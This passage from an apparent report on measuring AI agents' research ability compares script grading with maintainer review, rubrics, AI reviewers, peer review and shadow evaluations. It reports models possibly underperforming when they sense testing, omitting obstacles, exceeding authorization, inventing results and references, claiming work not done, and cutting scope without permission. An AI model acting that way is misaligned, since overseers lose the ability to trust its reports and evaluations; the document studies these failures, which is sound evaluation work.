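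Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold can also take judgment. OpenAI describes the High level in self-improvement as comparable to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. The tests behind the rating include finding the cause of failed experiments, writing faster code for a chip and reducing the time needed to train a small model. Several of these can be graded, but somebody has to decide what score amounts to a capable assistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi considers the tests too narrow to give a great picture but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

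Evaluators can also disagree about the measurements. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi speculates that this is why it did worse on some of the biology tests, whether or not it consciously chose to. A model that underperforms in tests could cross a threshold without triggering the safeguards.

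Thresholds also don't cover everything that matters. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But in two other tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that reduce these omissions, and launched the model while still investigating.

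Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work poorly to users. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra may still be consistent with that decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its authorization, and GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But a rule that no new model may report its work less faithfully than the last one would have blocked both releases. OpenAI evidently weighed how serious each problem was and what else the model offered.

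## How far do scores fall when the automatic grader is taken away?

Benchmarks leave out most judgment-heavy work, so their scores are probably too flattering, but this alone doesn't show by how much. Researchers have taken the automatic grader away in several experiments, and the results are easy to confuse because the experiments measure different things. In the data-mix example, the team could do any of the following:

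- Ask an agent to write code that removes duplicated pages, run the usual tests on the code, and then ask the engineer responsible for the data whether she would use it. The task stays the same, but the grading gets stricter.
- Ask an agent to improve the model's reasoning without telling it which test will decide its grade. A script still does the grading, but the agent can't follow its score while it works.
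- Ask an agent whether the team should keep the new mix. This task never had a score.

Most of the available measurements of how far scores fall come from stricter grading, and one comes from hiding the score. Almost none cover tasks that never had a score, although those are the tasks benchmarks leave out.

### Stricter grading of the same code

Open-source software projects are a good place to compare graders because they already have two. Automated tests check whether a change to the code works. Maintainers, the people who run the project, then decide whether to merge it into the official version.

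METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test results with manual review on a small set of tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects without seeing the tests. Each task had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's work passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then checked 15 of the submissions by hand for five kinds of defect. Every submission had at least three of the five, so none could be merged without changes.

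| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 submissions was good enough to merge, but 11 had already failed the tests, so only the other four help show whether the tests were too lenient. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The true share on these projects is probably below half, but four submissions are too few to conclude much more.

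The defects were fairly ordinary. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. Both projects are unusually strict about documentation and formatting, so agents may do better in projects with looser standards.

Seven months later, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, in which automated tests grade the solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes to the code, for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first comparison.

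METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review patches as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, the one defect that all four test-passing submissions had shared in the first comparison. The main analysis counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected. METR checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where a maintainer would merge a patch that had failed the tests.

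Maintainers can also be too strict or simply inconsistent. To measure this, METR gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's result by that figure:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of problems with a patch that maintainers accept}}{0.68}$$

A model that writes acceptable patches for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were 24.2 points higher than those from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

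The adjustment is reasonable but not exact, because it assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), and the adjusted score of 50% would be too high. But maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them. That would make the 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

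Fussiness over details doesn't fully explain this gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches reached 80%.

Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because they worked but were badly written. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because many of the additional passes were rejected for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 passes, only three more than Opus 4, but its code was noticeably better, so the pass count understated its progress.

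It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. METR considers these results weak evidence that the trends differ.

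METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so these estimates depend on extrapolation. METR trusts them only as evidence that the tests overstate the time horizon by a lot.

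All of these figures describe an agent that gets one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR says it isn't claiming the agents were incapable of passing one. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, and a second attempt might have fixed others. A fairer comparison with people would let the agents revise their work, and would measure the total time until a maintainer accepts the patch, including the maintainer's time. The models are also several generations old, so today's gap could be quite different.

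Research results can also shrink under stricter grading, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in InnovationEval. But that is a single project, and there is no research equivalent of the 95 problems that maintainers reviewed.

### Hiding the score from the agent

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric on four of TasteVal's tasks and ran two models six times on each. The models no longer had access to the validation data, the scores or the scoring code. They were told that a script would grade their final solutions on held-out data, but not how. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models' compute multipliers with those from the normal version of the tasks. A multiplier of 1 matches the experts.

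| Model | Multiplier with the metric (95% interval) | Multiplier without it (95% interval) | Share that remained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85) | 0.54 (0.23 to 1.34) | 49% (19% to 104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.28) | 0.057 (0.021 to 0.16) | 40% (13% to 110%) |

Hiding the metric seems to have cut both models' efficiency by at least half. Neither drop is statistically significant, though, since both intervals in the last column include 100%. With only four tasks, the results are compatible with both a fivefold drop and no drop for Opus 5.0.

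The experts could see their scores while the model could not, so the 0.54 multiplier doesn't compare them under equal conditions. If experts also needed twice as many GPU hours without the metric, Opus 5.0's multiplier would return to about 1.1. The experiment therefore estimates how much a visible score helps a model, but not whether models depend on one more than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the multipliers measured without the metric as lower bounds on how the models would compare with experts under equal conditions.

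In almost every run, the models built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and the resulting scores often predicted scores on the hidden test poorly. Benchmark builders usually decide for the agent what to measure, so this variant tests some judgment that the ordinary version doesn't.

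This still isn't much like research without a metric, because a correct metric exists and the agent has to guess it. In the published example task on multilingual training data, an agent that didn't know every language counted equally might sensibly concentrate on the languages with the most text. It would then lose marks for disagreeing with the task's builder about what mattered, even if its model were more useful to most readers. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to keep luck out of the results by not making the instructions too vague, which makes the scores fairer but leaves the agent less to decide.

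The two models differ by a factor of 8 with the metric and about 9.5 without it. This gives no sign that progress from one model to the next was slower when they couldn't see the score, but a comparison of two models on four tasks would reveal only a large difference.

### Messier tasks with a script still in charge

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* took another approach. METR kept its automatic graders but rated how much each task resembled untidy real work. It listed 16 "messiness" factors and gave a task one point for each factor that applied. Some of the factors are close to what makes work judgment-heavy:

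- The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer before submitting it.
- The instructions leave it unclear how the grader will weigh competing goals.
- A solution could satisfy the stated conditions and still be useless for the implied purpose.
- It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect.

Others are about a different kind of difficulty, such as a changing environment, mistakes the agent can't undo, or a resource that runs out.

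METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks, which take people from about a minute to many hours. The average was 3.2 points out of 16. For each additional point, agents' success rates were about 8.1 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain.

This line shouldn't be used to predict success rates on research, which lies outside the tested range. METR estimates that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15 points, roughly 6 to 12 points above its average task, while no task in the data scored above 8. At 8.1 percentage points per point, extending the line would lower the success rate by between 47 and 96 percentage points, but a success rate can't keep falling in a straight line once it approaches zero.

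Messiness affected agents' success rates more than how fast they improved. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. That counts against the idea that agents were improving only on clean tasks, at least within the range of messiness METR could test. But a program scored every task, so the result doesn't show whether agents improve as fast on work that no program can score.

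The effect on the level of scores may also be exaggerated. METR chose factors that its staff expected to hurt AI agents, and it acknowledges that the choice partly reflects the weaknesses of models at the time. The factors may match the weaknesses of newer models less well.

One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict which kinds of messiness will lower a model's score. METR took a task that required finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. These changes slowed people from 24 minutes to 53, but raised the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the question, which differed slightly from the file name, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files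 more thoroughly.

Jaffe and Sherburn later rated their own benchmark, TasteVal, on the same 16 factors. They gave its tasks an average of 7.5 points and put the average for METR's tasks at about 3.7. They concede that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research. They used the ratings to describe their tasks and didn't repeat METR's comparison of trends.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein, a co-author of the METR study, guessed that researchers would keep using time horizons but adjust them for factors like these. He also thought automatic scoring might be leading METR to overestimate models somewhat. Any such adjustment would be only as good as the data behind it, and there were no data for tasks as messy as writing a paper.

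### Tasks that never had a score

A simple formula shows what we would need to know about the missing tasks. Let $g$ be the share of the work that is gradable, $p$ the agent's success rate on that share, and $q$ its success rate on the rest. Its success rate on all the work is

$$\text{true success} = g\,p + (1-g)\,q$$

A benchmark made only of gradable tasks reports $p$, so it overstates true success by

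$$p - \left[g\,p + (1-g)\,q\right] = (1-g)(p-q)$$

In an invented example, if 60% of the work can be graded automatically and an agent succeeds on 80% of that work and 30% of the rest, its true success rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. A benchmark that includes only the gradable work would give a score of 0.80, which is 0.20 too high.

The bias is zero if all the work is gradable or if the agent is equally good at gradable and ungradable work. It can also be negative. METR points out that some benchmark builders select questions that the best models get wrong. An agent's score on such a benchmark could be lower than its success rate on ordinary work, gradable or not.

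The formula also shows why the effect of lenient grading must be separated from that of missing tasks. Suppose an expert would accept the agent's work on only 50% of the gradable tasks, although the work passes the script on 80%. True success is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the benchmark overstates it by 0.38. Lenient grading accounts for 0.30 of this and missing tasks for only 0.08. Attributing the whole 0.38 to missing tasks would exaggerate their effect almost fivefold. METR's two comparisons with code review measure only the effect of lenient grading, since every task in them came with tests.

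Of the three terms, only $p$ has been measured often, and those measurements cover benchmark tasks, which may not be typical of gradable work. The evidence on $g$ is thin and comes mainly from data on how people spend their time. Nobody has measured $q$ for AI research on a representative sample of tasks. The shadow evaluations are fairly similar to such a measurement, but two papers are too few to estimate a rate.

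A small test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* shows what measuring $q$ might involve. METR gave three models six pieces of real work from one of its own software projects. The tasks did not have to be checkable by a script. Maintainers scored each attempt by hand from 0 to 1, taking 3.5 minutes on average. The best model, o1, scored above 0.8 on two tasks and zero on the other four. One of those four required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, but none of the models' roughly 30 attempts fully succeeded.

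These results mix tasks that a script could have graded with tasks that it couldn't, so they don't isolate $q$. Another possible explanation for the failures is that the models didn't know the project. Outside contractors, who were also new to it, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same work, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

Epoch AI made a similar point in 2025 about ordinary email. A language model can write a good reply to a job offer, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free. Research also depends on this kind of background, including what a team tried last year and what it plans to do with a model. A low $q$ could therefore come from poor judgment or from missing information. An experiment would have to give agents the notes and conversations a researcher has to tell the two apart,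 and this might also be the easiest way to raise $q$.

Averaging can also overstate how well an agent would do on a whole research project. The formula suits a collection of separate tasks, but a project usually needs several kinds of work to go well at once. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent both builds the experiment correctly and draws the right conclusion. If the two are independent, the invented rates of 0.8 and 0.3 give a 24% success rate, compared with 60% from the formula. In practice, the success rate could be higher, because a good colleague might catch a wrong conclusion.

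Forecasters often care more about how fast scores rise than how high they are. The trend can be accurate even if the level is wrong. If $q$ is always the same fraction of $p$, then true success is also a fixed fraction of $p$. In the invented example, that fraction is 0.75, so true success doubles whenever the benchmark score doubles.

Forecasts based on time horizons are also much less sensitive to a large constant error than to a wrong growth rate. In a METR example from early 2025, AI systems reach a time horizon of one working month 4.8 years after the release of o1. They reach it 0.6 years later if the true time horizon is half the measured one, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time is twice as long. At the original growth rate, a constant sevenfold overstatement of the time horizon, roughly what METR found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would add a delay of about 1.7 years.

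Some evidence suggests that AI can improve at a similar pace on different kinds of work, even from very different levels. Rein says that when METR compared several domains, time horizons for operating ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard were only a couple of minutes, far shorter than for programming, but doubled about as fast. Self-driving seemed to improve more slowly. However, all of these domains have measurable outcomes, so they are weak evidence about work that lacks them.

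If $q$ rises more slowly than $p$, a benchmark that was only slightly wrong at first can become misleading. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.3 while $p$ rises from 0.8 to 1. The benchmark score rises by 20 points, but true success rises by only 12, from 0.60 to 0.72. The score is then at its maximum and can't show any further progress, which has to come from the 40% of the work the benchmark leaves out.

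## Can rubrics, AI judges or experts grade whole research projects instead?

To find out how well agents do judgment-heavy work, researchers need a grader other than a script. In the data-mix example, suppose an agent spends a week on the original request and returns a ten-page paper on why the new mix hurts reasoning and what to do about it. The team could mark the paper against a list of criteria, give it to an AI judge, submit it to a conference, or ask someone who has spent months on the same question to assess it. Researchers have tried all four methods on whole projects, and each has different problems.

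### Rubrics written in advance

A rubric replaces a hard question, such as whether a paper is good, with many easier ones. PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) was an early template for grading long research tasks this way. Agents must replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, without the original code. The builders developed each rubric with the paper's authors. Each is a tree that splits the replication into smaller and smaller parts, until each leaf is a requirement that a grader can mark as 0 or 1. Each larger part's score is the weighted average of the scores of the parts below it. An AI judge marks the leaves, and the builders tested it against human graders.

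A tree gives partial credit, but only for things its writers thought of. Suppose the team's rubric gives 0.3 for reproducing the drop in reasoning, 0.1 for testing each of five listed causes, and 0.2 for naming the cause that the evidence supports. An agent that reproduces the drop, tests three causes and makes a case for one of them scores 0.8. Another agent reproduces the drop and then notices that the reasoning test marks many correct answers wrong, so the new mix may have done no harm. If nobody listed a faulty test as a possible cause, this agent scores 0.3, although its finding is probably worth more to the team.

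The problem is smaller in PaperBench because the published paper shows what a complete replication contains. *Into the Unknown* uses rubrics for research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the follow-ups are exploratory like this one and have no single metric to improve.

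The scientists also listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts, or about seven per problem. Having a model write the drafts saves expert time, but experts can correct a bad criterion in a draft more easily than they can notice a missing one.

The rubric items fall into three sets: integrity (the paper is honest about what the agent did), completeness (the required files are there) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's bar). If $p_k$ is the share of items passed in set $k$, a paper is valid only if

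$$p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1$$

GPT-6 Astra grades each submission four times, and an item passes only if it passes at least three times. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, one per problem. None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows results for five of the agents, and its third column combines completeness and sufficiency.

| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Papers that passed every integrity item |
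|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

The overall result of zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent items would pass all of them only 13% of the time. Also, 128 of the papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, and few conference reviewers would reject a paper for that. If passing 90% of the items were enough, 12 of the 135 papers would meet the scientists' bar for sufficiency, including four by GPT-6 Astra.

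The integrity failures are harder to excuse. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Some of this looks more like carelessness than deceit. Claude Fable 5 planned experiments at two settings, but its launch script covered only one. It then copied the script's list into a program that checked for missing runs, so the program reported 41 of 41 complete when four planned runs were missing.

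GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring contestant, and it may favor work that resembles its own. Company alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed more items than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a second judge from another company would be a quick check, since grading all 135 papers took 63 hours, or less than half an hour each.

The rubrics are also poorly suited to grading failure that may be legitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset. It tried many times to improve the method, then wrote up the shortfall and stopped. The benchmark's builders count this as insufficient backtracking and fault the agent for giving up, not for the negative finding. But if the scientist's idea can't work, giving up is eventually correct, and a rubric that requires the idea to succeed can't credit an agent for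 recognizing this.

The builders also examined 64 runs by hand and found that in 21 of them the agent cut the scope of the work without permission. They concede that such changes can be reasonable in research. The test doesn't cover choosing the question, because the scientist supplies the direction and the agent sees every condition in advance.

### AI reviewers and the files behind a paper

An AI judge can also review a paper without a rubric for its specific question, much as a conference referee would. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a reviewer can be trusted. In its ResearchArena setup, three coding agents chose their own questions within 13 areas of computer science, ran the experiments and wrote 117 papers. The agents were Kimi Code (running K2.5), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6), and newer models have since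 overtaken all three.

An existing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, read each paper and scored it on the 0-to-10 scale of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. It also scored 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. The three coding agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together.

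| Papers | AI score, paper only | AI score, with files | Paper contradicts files | Fake references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted | 5.59 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human, rejected | 5.34 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

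Based on the first column, Claude Code writes about as well as the average human who submits to ICLR. But the reviewer barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones. The scores had standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75 in the two groups, so if they were normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

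Zhang and colleagues compare the AI reviewer's gap of 0.25 points with a gap of 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. This comparison favors the humans because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept. A new set of human reviewers would almost certainly show a smaller gap.

The files revealed problems that no one could have found from the papers alone. Kimi Code invented results and reported baselines it had never run. It planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time on the work. Codex seldom misreported anything, but it often ran a small pilot study and described it as one. An AI reviewer that reads only the paper may reward both habits, because an invented table looks real and a modest claim looks sound.

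Scores fell when the AI reviewers could see the files, though this may not explain the whole drop. The reviewers and their instructions also changed, and each agent reviewed its own papers along with others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standards of a top conference. They knew that agents had written the papers, and they mainly checked for integrity because they could do so objectively, by comparing reported numbers with the results files. They left novelty to the AI reviewers, so the study provides stronger evidence about honesty and rigor than about the quality of the ideas.

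Nobody inspected the files behind the human papers either, and some would presumably have failed. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells such checks, found 50 invented citations that peer reviewers had missed in papers under review for ICLR.

A check like this also depends on what researchers release. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its code, or between its reported results and those obtained by running the code. Where the necessary files are available, a program can grade part of the work by looking for such mismatches, but it can't determine whether an honest paper was worth writing.

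### Blind peer review

Researchers could submit papers by agents to conferences, which already have people who judge research, without saying who wrote them. Epoch AI recommends using existing human judging in this way and cites the 2025 International Math Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. But unlike olympiad judges, conference reviewers lack criteria refined over decades and don't judge work on problems with known solutions.

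Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. The system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for an ICLR workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi got into the main program of ACL, a large conference on language technology. People helped with that paper's manuscript, internal review and replies to reviewers.

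What an acceptance shows depends on how consistent reviewers are. In the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, where a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of all decisions, according to Kirgis and colleagues. These figures fit together. If each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers, and the other committee rejects a share $r$ of those, then

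$$\text{share of decisions in dispute} = 2ar$$

With $a = 0.25$ and $r = 0.5$, the committees disagree on 25% of the papers. If they chose at random, $r$ would be 0.75 and they would disagree on 37.5%. So under these assumptions, the committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by choosing at random.

Luck matters more when a developer can try many times. If each of an agent's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and doesn't have to disclose the rest. The papers in ResearchArena cost about $9 each to produce, so 20 would cost about $180. AI Scientist-v2's result is more informative than most because its developers disclosed all three workshop submissions, though workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference.

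Reviewers also have little time for each paper. NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line, so they could easily miss invented results like those found in ResearchArena. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a system called ScientistTwo produced 86 papers from 107 problems, and human reviewers read only 33 of them. Agents could do some checks that people rarely do, such as rerunning a published calculation, which can take a person days or weeks.

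### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, someone who has spent months on the same question assesses the paper. Kirgis and his coauthors run these as part of CRUX, a group with members from universities, government and non-profits. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces the group and surveys ten earlier open-world evaluations, which test AI systems on real tasks that are hard to specify precisely and grade automatically. In CRUX's first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It is easy to check whether an app is in the store, but a finished research paper doesn't show that the agent learned anything useful.

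For their research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues took one question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. The Personas paper is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

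The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the agent software OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, and web access. It could also request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form.

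People intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were nearly unreadable. The authors then reviewed the results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
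| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. The reviewer was also interested in one result from the Personas run, that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

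The logs show five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They rejected good hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented these negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without creativity, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, settled on arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could work.
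- They managed resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and the Personas agent ended its exploration after five hours, although it had planned 42.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive. Yet the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The two findings may be compatible, because a paper fails the integrity check for any mismatch with its records, while Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs for deception. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also instructed to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the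 final paper.

To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 caused the problems, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. Sol did better at finding a dataset with a real shift, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The researchers themselves judged the result to be similar, and the study reports no score from the paper's author for this run.

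### How much weight the two rejections can bear

The two rejections alone are very weak evidence against the agents. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were right, two independent papers would both be rejected 49% of the time. The case against the agents therefore depends on how bad the papers were and on the logs. The team spent over a hundred hours analyzing those logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

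The study also had no human control group. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time, and a capable researcher new to the question might also write a poor paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had to answer only one question from each paper, left much of their budget unspent, and lost marks for poor reasoning and poor choice of data, not for doing too little. This is a good argument that more time wouldn't have fixed these papers, but it doesn't show that a person would have done better under the same conditions.

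The graders had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own preferred answers, and they were coauthors of the study. The Personas reviewer added that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, a comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The criticism may be fair, but a reviewer who had never seen the original paper couldn't have made it.

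On the other hand, many of the criticisms don't depend on who makes them. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which it would be no matter who wrote the paper. Outsiders can examine the Personas agent's paper and logs, but the researchers have withheld the TabPFN agent's because the original paper isn't public yet.

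Hiding the author's identity might not help much. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who didn't know where documents came from labeled the AI agents' research proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews. They also wrongly suspected roughly 40% of the human papers, so the suspicion can hurt human authors too. Using an outside expert with no answer of their own to defend would still remove one bias, even if the style revealed that an AI wrote the work.

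Another objection is that the software around the model caused the failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. But the two papers had similar faults despite this difference, and Sol repeated most of them in other software. A reader of the team's essay argues that budgeting time and deciding when work is finished are abilities of the whole system, not just the model. That distinction matters for explaining the failures, but a laboratory that delegates research to an agent relies on the whole system.

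The setup may have encouraged negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer. A human team in that position could have dropped the project.

Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. To limit any bias, they recruited collaborators with other views, recorded predictions in advance and published disagreements. Some of the results went against the skeptics' views. Nine of 11 coauthors had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug.

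The researchers plan to repeat shadow evaluations regularly, with more papers and newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They also want people who disagree with them to join the core team. *Into the Unknown* already offers some evidence on newer models. In 34 of the 64 runs its builders examined, agents recognized an unmet requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a worse solution instead of trying to meet the requirement. This resembles what happened in the shadow evaluations, although the scientists had supplied the direction.

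### When the AI reviewers agreed with the experts

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations made many of the criticisms that the experts later made. They objected that the Personas agent had picked convenient traits and that six failed signals didn't prove the TabPFN agent's general claim. The agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. If such a reviewer is accurate, companies could use its verdicts as rewards in training, and models might learn to do research that no script can grade.

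But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To measure accuracy, researchers also need to know how often the reviewer rejects good papers. They could start by giving it the original authors' papers without saying who wrote them, along with other papers of varying quality.

There are already reasons for doubt. The internal reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. It also mixed the most damaging faults in with many minor ones, so the agents treated them all as about equally important. One of the outside tools, the same Stanford reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. When AI reviewers disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe.

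### Comparing the methods

| Method | Openness of the task | Cost of grading | Sample | Repeatability | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
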